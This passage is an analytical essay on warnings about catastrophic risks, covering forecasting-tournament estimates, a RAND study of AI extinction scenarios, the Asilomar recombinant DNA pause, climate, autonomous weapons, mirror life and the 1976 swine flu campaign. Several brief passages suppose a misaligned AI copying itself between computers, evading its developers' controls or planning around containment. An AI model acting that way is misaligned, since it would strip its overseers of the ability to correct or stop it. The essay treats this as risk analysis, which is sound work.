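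According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The superforecasters' medians for the three dangers were as follows, with the figures for engineered pathogens coming from a separate survey of the participants:

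| Chance by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |

Superforecasters ranked nuclear war as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They evidently expected most people to survive a nuclear war, but thought that an AI system able to kill a tenth of humanity might well kill the rest. AI experts gave much higher estimates for AI, with a 12% chance of a catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

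Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in months of debate, although the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments.

The exact numbers are questionable. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The estimates may also depend heavily on how the organisers asked the question. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("one in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the answer format would affect the tournament's participants less, since they were more used to thinking about probabilities, but nobody had tested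 how much less.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked the answers to 38 short-term questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

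These results don't clearly favour the people who worry about AI, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions and the more accurate forecasters did not share a particular view about extinction. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will improve quickly can still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. However, the superforecasters' long-range figures for AI now look out of date, since they expected much slower progress. They gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

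Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that helped develop Cold War nuclear strategy, asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), explains that his team set out to defend the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out for AI to wipe out. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis.

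A nuclear war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population. Even if an AI system fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the places that would burn best, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's farmland.

Pathogens were a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that together killed nearly everyone, and that AI could be used to spread them. The hard part would be reaching isolated groups and killing the remaining survivors, who would be hiding and fighting back.

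According to ABC News, the RAND report also found that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. This could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions. In the report's biological scenario, humans still planned and carried out the attack.

RAND's work makes extinction look much harder to cause than many warnings imply, and it is a useful correction for anyone who equates nuclear war with extinction. It can't settle how likely extinction is, because the team considered only methods that people already understand, and a superintelligence might find others. The study also barely weakens the case for worrying about catastrophic risk, since an AI system could do terrible harm without killing everyone.

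RAND also found pathogens a more plausible route to extinction than nuclear weapons, whereas the tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear war seven times as likely as pathogens to cause it. In 2020 Ord had also ranked pandemics above nuclear war, giving engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of destroying humanity's future within a century and nuclear war 1 in 1,000. He gave AI 1 in 10, and he and the superforecasters both ranked it as the greatest risk. His estimates covered permanent collapse as well as extinction, but that hardly explains why his figure for pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters'.

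## Other technologies and dangers that scientists ranked with nuclear weapons

Scientists have compared several other dangers to nuclear weapons since the 1970s. How well people respond to such warnings evidently depends on more than their accuracy. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974 over a danger that proved much smaller than they feared. Climate scientists had much better evidence when they called for large cuts in emissions in 1988, but emissions kept rising.

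### The pause in genetic engineering

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They can, for example, splice an animal gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies when it divides. One cell multiplies into billions, each carrying the gene, and the bacteria may also make the protein it encodes. Drug companies now make insulin this way.

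The dispute over recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his student Janet Mertz were studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Mertz planned an experiment, never carried out, to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, telephoned Berg to object because he feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes among people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes Pollack's later description of such research as a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

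Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the later dispute. He describes laboratories in which biologists handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. SV40 had also contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz was already uneasy about genetic engineering and dropped the project.

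In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*. Other laboratories soon planned to do the same with DNA from many species. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
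- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

They also urged caution with other animal DNA, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly anyone had done experiments on the hazards.

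Many scientists protested, but researchers everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* compared the pause to the attempt in 1939 to stop physicists from publishing their work on fission. The eleven people who signed the 1974 letter could have done the experiments they were asking others to give up. They included Cohen and Boyer, who had developed the technique, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, whereas no physicist as prominent as Fermi had signed Szilard's appeal.

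### The rules made at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They decided to end the pause and replace it with safety rules. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the main principle, which was to match the strength of the precautions to the estimated risk. They described four levels:

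- **Minimal risk.** Researchers wear laboratory coats and do not eat, drink or smoke at work.
- **Low risk.** They also stop pipetting by mouth, keep visitors out, and use safety cabinets for work that could release droplets.
- **Moderate risk.** They wear gloves and keep the air pressure in the room low, so that air flows in rather than out. They use only bacteria and plasmids that multiply poorly outside the laboratory.
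- **High risk.** They work behind airlocks, shower on the way out, and treat the air and waste before releasing them.

They put off a few experiments altogether, including ones with DNA from highly dangerous microbes and genes for toxins.

Weakened bacteria were the most original part of the plan, because they would protect people even if someone made a mistake. For some riskier experiments, the NIH later required a system in which no more than one cell in 100 million would keep the new DNA alive outside the laboratory. If an accident released a million such cells, the chance that any of them would do so would be at most about 1%. The safeguard could still fail if a dying bacterium first passed its DNA to a healthy one.

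Berg and colleagues expected to revise the rules, which they wanted to be strictest at the beginning, when researchers knew least. They said experience might show that many of the dangers were smaller or less likely than they suspected. The NIH issued similar rules in June 1976.

### The atom and the cell

Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements helped reveal the structure of DNA, thought the rules missed the point. In a 1976 letter to *Science*, reprinted in his memoir *Heraclitean Fire* (Chargaff, 1978), he argued that an escaped organism would be worse than a bomb in one way. "You can stop splitting the atom," he wrote, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". He asked Congress to ban the use of bacteria that live in people, license research on safer ones, and eventually move all the work to one place, such as the old biological weapons centre at Fort Detrick. In the memoir,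 he wrote that science had twice crossed a line by mistreating a nucleus, first the atom's and then the cell's.

The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded after the war, made the comparison more cautiously. In *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976), it pledged to watch over gene transfer as steadfastly as it had watched over the splitting of the atom. It warned that the deliberate spread of new germs might soon rival the threat from nuclear weapons. But it thought the nuclear problem had been simpler in one respect, because people could avoid nuclear war by not using the weapons, whereas biologists could cause harm by accident while trying to cure disease. It did not recommend a particular set of rules because its members were too divided.

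Robert Sinsheimer, who led the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, was more worried about whether people were wise enough to use the technique. In August 1975 he said that mankind had not "earned the right to try it", because nobody could foresee the results. Dixon (1975) reported the speech in *Tinkering with genes* and added his own comparison with the atomic physics that had led to Hiroshima. Sinsheimer came close to that comparison when he called biologists "the custodians of great and terrible power", as quoted in Time.

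Sinsheimer wanted recombinant DNA research to continue under stricter national rules, which he called for in December 1976 so that people could enjoy its benefits safely. Berg complained that month that Sinsheimer was campaigning against recombinant DNA as too dangerous while seeking money for a laboratory to study it. But the laboratory was a high-containment one, so seeking money for it was roughly consistent with wanting stricter precautions.

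The argument soon spread beyond scientists. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the moderate-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT. Opponents of the research went to court, and Congress and several states considered laws. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now called the critics "kooks" and "incompetents". Fredrickson counts about five years of recriminations before scientists and the public made peace. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that nothing since the early atomic weapons had caused so much dismay.

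### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

Researchers tested some of the dangers directly. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Specialists in gut infections also concluded that the weakened laboratory strain, K-12, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic even if it carried foreign genes. Biologists learned that species exchange genes in nature more often than they had thought, so the experiments broke fewer natural barriers than Chargaff supposed.

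Starting in 1979, the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA experiments in several steps. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that most of these experiments no longer needed any special regulation and that good high schools taught them. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of them without a documented hazard to public health.

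Evidence may not have been the only reason governments loosened the rules. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that competition between countries and the growth of a biotechnology industry also pushed them to do so. Yi's account of the industry fits this. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. While racing to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules by using a plasmid before the NIH had certified it.

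This history can be read as a false alarm. Berg himself accepts that the scientists who saw no risk turned out to be right. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* made a harsher argument in the 1970s, blaming biologists for giving politicians and "professional doomsayers" an issue to exploit. On this view, the biologists would have saved everyone years of trouble by saying nothing.

The other reading is that caution did little harm while scientists learned what they needed to know. The pause lasted seven months. Human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982, so the rules did not delay the first important drug for long. Berg thought that scientists won the public's trust and avoided restrictive national laws by raising the alarm themselves. One contemporary editorial, preserved by the National Library of Medicine, expressed the wish that nuclear engineers and pesticide chemists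 had been as careful.

These readings are compatible, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist. In 1974 nobody had done the experiments that later reassured people, and a short delay was a small sacrifice for finding out. The case for caution is weaker for the years after 1976, when evidence was accumulating and the strictest rules still applied. Berg also organised the pause whose benefits he describes. He can't show that Congress would have passed harsher laws without it, and the public debate that nearly led to such laws began with his letter.

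The good safety record also covers only laboratory accidents, and the comparison with the bomb was wrong about those. The federation's fear of deliberate misuse was harder to dismiss. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union was a party to it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme that used genetic engineering. Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent from Asilomar and could have raised the threat there.

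### The Toronto climate conference

In June 1988 the Canadian government and two United Nations agencies brought hundreds of scientists and officials to Toronto. Their statement, *The Changing Atmosphere*, called atmospheric pollution an uncontrolled experiment whose final consequences "could be second only to a global nuclear war". It predicted global warming and rising seas, and said harm had already begun in many places. Two months later Pugwash (1988) asked scientists to widen their concerns beyond nuclear war to include environmental destruction.

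The conference asked for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Campaigners had wanted 50% from industrialised countries, according to *Changing Atmosphere conference in Toronto*, a post on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays. Instead, emissions from fossil fuels rose by about a third between 1988 and 2005.

Governments did respond in other ways. They set up a scientific panel on climate change later in 1988 and agreed on treaties in 1992, 1997 and 2015. Solar and wind power are now cheap, partly because governments subsidised them for decades. But carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 351 parts per million at the time of the conference to about 430 in 2025, according to All Our Yesterdays. The level before industrialisation was about 280, so the amount humans have added has more than doubled since the warning, from about 71 parts per million to about 150.

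Scientists have confirmed the warming that the Toronto statement predicted. They can't confirm its comparison with nuclear war in the same way, because that comparison was about the possible eventual consequences of climate change. The phrase "second only to" also doesn't specify how far apart the two dangers are. Climate change could cause immense harm and still kill far fewer people than the famine after a large nuclear war.

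### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He was worried about genetics, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included machines more intelligent than people. Joy thought that small groups might one day be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas a nuclear bomb also requires materials and factories. He added that the new technologies could reproduce, while "a bomb is blown up only once".

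Joy asked for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research. He suggested that governments check that researchers complied, as they had tried to do with biological weapons, and that scientists swear an oath. But he didn't say exactly which experiments should stop. Geneticists, chemists and computer scientists would all have had to agree, and each group could point to great benefits from its work.

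Joy's essay attracted enormous attention, but governments did nearly the opposite of what he wanted. In 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years, though it also ordered a study that included the safety of self-replicating machines. Joy had taken his most frightening scenario, in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed all living things, from the engineer Eric Drexler. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague wrote that factories would not need such robots. That is a better answer to the fear of an accident than to the worry that somebody might build them on purpose.

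Of the three technologies Joy warned about in his essay, nanotechnology is now feared less, while intelligent machines are the subject of the 2023 extinction statement. Readers who dismissed the essay in 2010 because nothing had happened would have been right about nanotechnology, but it was too early to judge his warning about intelligent machines.

### Autonomous weapons

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and thousands of AI researchers signed it. The letter said these weapons had been described as the third revolution in warfare, "after gunpowder and nuclear arms". It called for a ban on offensive ones "beyond meaningful human control".

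The comparison was about how much the weapons would change war, and the letter did not suggest that they could end humanity. It also said they would spread more widely than nuclear weapons had, because they need no rare materials. Cheap mass production would make them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", available to terrorists and dictators.

Governments had begun discussing such weapons in Geneva in 2014. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, and after more than a decade they have not produced a ban. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia opposed. Meanwhile, the war in Ukraine gave both armies a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts them off from their pilots.

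The letter mentioned the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, because governments adopted it before any army had used the lasers widely. But armies had little need to blind enemy soldiers permanently, whereas an army that gives up autonomous drones while its enemy keeps them may lose battles.

### Mirror life

The amino acids in natural proteins are almost all "left-handed", and the sugars in DNA are "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would have both the other way round. Nobody has made one, and it would probably take at least another decade. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try. They gave the following reasons:

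1. Immune systems recognise and break down germs by the shapes of their molecules, and many of these defences would not work on mirror molecules.
2. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check would mostly be unable to attack a mirror one.
3. The bacterium could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol.
4. It might therefore spread widely and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, with no way to call it back.

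The warning relied on this argument rather than on a comparison with nuclear weapons, but it described harm on a similar scale. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong new evidence shows they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Kate Adamala, a co-author, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the work.

Several authors helped start the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and philanthropic foundations have paid for its meetings on which research should be off limits, including one in Paris and one in Manchester in 2025. A bioethics committee at UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. It could cheaply produce drugs that last a long time because the body is slow to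 break down mirror proteins, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium.

Researchers have held back so far, but they have given up little by doing so. Holding back will be harder if someone gets close to making a mirror cell or if a company comes to depend on mirror ribosomes.

### What made restraint possible

| Warning | Comparison with nuclear weapons | Request | What followed |
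|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Chargaff thought new life harder to stop than atom splitting | A pause on two kinds of experiment, then safety rules | Researchers complied, and the NIH later relaxed the rules |
| Atmosphere, 1988 | "Second only to a global nuclear war" | A 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005 | Treaties, but much higher emissions |
| Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, 2000 | Easier to obtain than nuclear weapons, and able to reproduce | Giving up dangerous research | More funding |
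| Autonomous weapons, 2015 | Third revolution in warfare, after nuclear arms | A ban on offensive weapons without human control | Talks, but no ban |
| Mirror life, 2024 | None needed for the argument | No creation of mirror organisms | Restraint so far |

Both cases of restraint involved small communities of researchers, which made agreement easier to arrange. In 1974 a few famous biologists could reach nearly everyone who knew how to do the experiments, whereas cutting emissions required changes from billions of people. But even a small community needs nearly all its members to agree. Nuclear physics was also a small field in 1939, and one laboratory in Paris was enough to defeat Szilard's plan.

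A specific request helps people see what they have to do. Biologists could check whether an experiment was on the 1974 list, while Joy's readers couldn't tell which research to give up. The Toronto target was also specific, but governments missed it. Specific requests seem to help people who are already willing to comply, and to do much less to persuade others.

Commercial stakes explain more. Companies had little invested in recombinant DNA in 1974, whereas the world economy ran on fossil fuels in 1988. Even with recombinant DNA, researchers broke the rules once the race for insulin was under way. Berg doubts that the Asilomar model would work on later disputes, partly because "economic self-interest" complicates them and opponents have had time to harden their positions. The ozone layer is an exception, since chemical companies made a lot of money from the gases that destroyed it, yet governments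 agreed in 1987 to phase those gases down. Manufacturers could sell substitutes, so high stakes may matter less when people can give up a dangerous technology and still get what they want from it.

Biologists began their pause in 1974, before laboratory tests had reassured them. Those later tests allowed the NIH to relax its rules. The prospect of such tests may also have made the pause easier to accept, since researchers could expect it to end. Scientists can test how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules, but they can't test a whole mirror bacterium without making the organism they fear.

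Frontier AI is a hard case by these standards. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and the March 2023 letter made a specific request of them. But few of their employees signed it, whereas the people who would have done the experiments signed the 1974 letter. Far more money is also at stake than there was for Stanford's biologists, and tests of existing models can't provide the kind of reassurance that Rowe and Martin's mouse experiments did.

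These five cases can't prove any of this. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example here. The cases are also ones that people still remember. Asilomar is famous partly because the pause held and its organisers wrote much of its history, and Joy's essay because a well-known technologist published it in a popular magazine. Nobody has a list of the warnings that newspapers ignored, or of the dangerous experiments that researchers decided not to do. A fairer test would collect every such warning from a given period before looking at what happened next.

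## What the comparison with pandemics explains and what it hides

The 2023 extinction statement lists pandemics before nuclear war, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's press release left them out, and most of the argument since then has been about nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks said in the release that he included pandemics because they "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". He was right about the public, but specialists had warned of a pandemic for years, and an international board monitoring the world's preparedness published its first report three months before China reported the new disease. Governments were still unprepared, even though the kind of early institutions that Hendrycks wanted for AI already existed for pandemics.

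### What a virus shows better than a bomb

Unlike a bomb, which goes off once in one place, a virus makes copies of itself, and each copy can make more, so a small release can do harm everywhere. That makes a virus the closer comparison for the fear of a misaligned AI system copying itself from computer to computer.

Exponential growth looks small until late. Suppose 10 people catch a virus and the total doubles every four days. It reaches 320 after 20 days, about 10,000 after 40 and about 330,000 after 60. In a country of 300 million, that is one person in about 900, and most people won't know anyone who has been ill. At the same rate, a tenth of the country will have caught it less than four weeks later. AI progress resembles this only if there is recursive self-improvement, which Amodei believes has begun. If progress came from adding chips and researchers at a steady rate, people would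 have more time to notice it.

The nuclear comparison also makes people think of a leader who decides to attack, although several of the near misses were accidents. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) treats natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate releases as possible causes of the same catastrophe. An influenza virus that spread through China and the Soviet Union in 1977 closely resembled strains from 20 to 30 years earlier, and many researchers think it escaped from a laboratory. AI could likewise do harm through misuse or misalignment.

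Pandemics show why some preparation has to happen before a threat appears. Once a new virus is spreading, a government may have only weeks to respond, which is too little time to train laboratory staff or build a vaccine factory. Alignment research may also have to start early, if it takes years and dangerous systems arrive quickly.

### The February 2020 essay

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, wrote an essay that relied on this idea of unnoticed growth. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a shortened version published by Fortune, Shumer (2026) asked readers to remember February 2020, when few people were worried about a virus overseas. About three weeks later their lives had changed completely. He thought AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

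The Fortune version is about jobs and doesn't mention extinction. Shumer wrote that he could describe an app to an AI model, leave for four hours and come back to finished software. He expected lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years, and advised them to buy a subscription and practise for an hour a day.

The essay *Something Big Is Happening* had received more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia. It spread mainly on X, which counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so many fewer people will have read it to the end.

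Many replies to Shumer's essay criticized its comparison with COVID-19. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, called it "fundamentally wrong" and said that economic data contradicted it. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, liked parts of the essay but made the comparison his first objection. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*, accepted that AI can do complex tasks at record speed but called his tone and conclusions irresponsible. Pavón made the most specific objection in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. He wrote that COVID-19 was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability law before it changes anything.

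Pavón makes a good objection to Shumer's timing. Shumer expected the change to take years, so a story about three weeks in 2020 made his forecast sound more sudden than it was. The objection is weaker against the extinction warnings, because the actions of an AI system that had escaped its developers' control would not depend on organizations deciding to buy it.

February 2020 is also a persuasive example because everyone knows what happened in March. In February 1976 well-informed people were just as alarmed about a new virus, and the pandemic they feared never came.

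### What the comparison hides

Quarantine works partly because a virus, though it evolves, can't plan a way around it. A capable misaligned AI system might look for one. Public health has little experience with opponents that plan. Nuclear history offers more, since rival governments spied on each other and hid their weapons.

Unlike pandemics, AI is a product that people pay for because it is useful, so limits on it take something away from them, and the companies have a reason to resist. The comparison can also obscure the fact that developers choose what to train and when to release it, because it makes AI look like a natural event that people can only prepare for. Anthropic, for example, could postpone its next training run by six weeks. Pavón's point about institutions is therefore encouraging as well as dismissive, because institutions that slow AI down could also make it safer.

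Pandemics happen often enough for people to estimate how common they are. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or about one every 27 years, which is a chance of roughly 4% a year. But a record this short can mislead. In 1976 the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought they came every 11 years. A mild outbreak spread in 1977, but the next pandemic didn't come until 2009. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

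No known natural pandemic has come close to killing everyone. The 1918 influenza killed as many as 50 million people, or 2.8% of the world's population, according to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than usual died in the first two years of COVID-19, which is about 0.2%. These events are good evidence that pandemics can be catastrophic, but very little evidence that one could cause extinction. An engineered pathogen might be worse, though forecasters disagree widely about how likely that is. The 2023 statement calls pandemics a "societal-scale" risk, so its signers did not have to believe that a pandemic could end humanity.

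### AI as a possible cause of a pandemic

Another worry is that AI might help someone start a pandemic. That could happen even if AI itself is not much like a pandemic, because a chatbot that never copied itself or planned anything could still explain a laboratory procedure to someone who would misuse it.

The claim that AI could help someone cause a pandemic needs different evidence from the claim that AI resembles one. To test the first claim, researchers have to compare what people can do with and without the model, and find out which steps still require practical skill or rare materials. Similarities between AI systems and viruses don't help with that. The remedies differ too. To reduce the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, developers can block dangerous requests, companies that make DNA can check their customers, and governments can pay for faster vaccine development. Faster vaccines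 would help against any pathogen, so they are worth having even if AI turns out to make little difference.

The causal link also means that the risks from AI and pandemics on the statement's list partly overlap. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that AI raised the chance of an engineered pandemic this decade from 1% to 1.5%. The extra half a percentage point would belong to both risks, so anyone who added them together would count it twice.

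### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976 influenza broke out at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most of the sick recruits had an ordinary strain, but some had a "swine flu" virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. One recruit died. Blood tests showed that the new virus had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits, and that people under 50 had no antibodies to it.

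In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), David Sencer and Donald Millar describe what followed. Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency responsible for fighting epidemics, and Millar helped run the campaign. They had to decide quickly because manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have stopped production for months. The CDC recommended vaccinating the whole country, arguing in a memo that the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

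President Ford announced the plan alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines, and Congress provided the $137 million budget. Manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine until the government took on their liability for side effects, which made many people suspect something was wrong with it. Health workers still vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. Swine flu did not reappear, but doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in people who had received the vaccine. Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December. In February the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

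*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review for Califano's department, put the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination at about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of dying from it at 1 in 2 million. For 45 million vaccinated people, that means roughly 430 cases and 22 deaths.

Those deaths alone don't show that the campaign was a mistake. The 1918 pandemic killed about 546,000 Americans, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. If a vaccine could have prevented half of those deaths, vaccinating people would have saved more lives than it cost on average as long as the chance of another such pandemic was above

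22 ÷ 273,000 ≈ 0.008%

or about 1 in 12,000. Nearly everyone involved thought the chance was higher than that.

But the government could also have made the vaccine and waited. A member of the CDC's advisory committee proposed this in March. Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer should have separated the decision to manufacture, which was urgent, from the decision to vaccinate, which was not. A second outbreak of a certain size could have triggered vaccination. Some sceptical state officials told them their states could have vaccinated people within two months of such an outbreak. Sencer and Millar reply that officials at the time feared the virus would spread faster than that. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne also defends his opposition to stockpiling as based on the science available.

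Whether waiting was safe depended on how many people each patient would infect. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006) cites an estimate of 1.1 to 1.2 for the Fort Dix virus, but nobody had that estimate in 1976. Starting from 200 infected people, ten more rounds of infection at 1.2 would produce about 1,200 new cases in the last round (200 × 1.2¹⁰). At 2, which is nearer to estimates for 1918, the last round would have about 205,000. Ten rounds of influenza take roughly a month, so a two-month delay would have been harmless at 1.2 and disastrous at 2.

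Sencer and his superiors also refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. Their official position was that it was a "strong possibility" with an unknown probability, which no later news could clearly contradict. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked in effect what evidence would make them change course, but didn't get a proper answer. AI companies and governments could answer his question in advance by naming the test results or incidents that would lead them to stop a training run.

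A trigger is harder to choose for extinction than for a pandemic. In a chapter called *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg admit that nobody could confirm the return of a 1918-style virus without waiting for deaths: "Somewhere in the world, some people have to die." Waiting for deaths would be useless with a danger that might kill everyone at once. A trigger for AI would have to occur well before the harm, such as a model evading its developers' controls.

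### The warnings of 2019

The WHO and the World Bank created the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In September 2019 the Board warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. It asked for seven actions, including permanent national spending on preparedness, more research on vaccines and better coordination by the United Nations. It complained of a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend money during an outbreak and forget the threat afterwards.

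COVID-19 appeared in December 2019. A year after the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's first report called for seven actions, its *A World in Disorder* (2020) found little progress on any of them.

The timing makes the Board look more prophetic than it was. It predicted the right kind of disease but not the date, and would presumably have published much the same report if COVID-19 had come ten years later. Governments also could not have rebuilt their health systems in three months. Better evidence of neglect comes from the Board's review of the advice that earlier panels gave after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola epidemic. The Board found that governments had carried out much of that advice poorly or not at all.

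A second warning came on 24 October 2019, when researchers published a ranking of 195 countries by their ability to handle epidemics. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and no country was fully prepared, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). The United States ranked first with 83.5, but more than a million Americans later died of COVID-19.

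*The U.S. and COVID-19*, published by the GHS Index four months into the pandemic, explained that a high score did not mean a country was ready. The United States had excellent laboratories and disease monitoring, but it ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. The index mostly measured a country's abilities and could not predict whether leaders would use them or whether people would trust those leaders. A ranking of countries by their AI safety institutes and published plans could go wrong in the same way.

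### The costs of the two mistakes

Ignoring a true warning cost far more than acting on a false one. The swine flu campaign cost less than $500 million in 2005 dollars, while the World Bank had estimated that another pandemic like the one in 1918 would cost $3 trillion. Better preparation would have prevented only part of the harm from COVID-19, but preventing even a small part would have justified a great many unnecessary vaccination campaigns. Sencer and Millar, who were defending their own decision, conclude that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little, and these figures support their conclusion.

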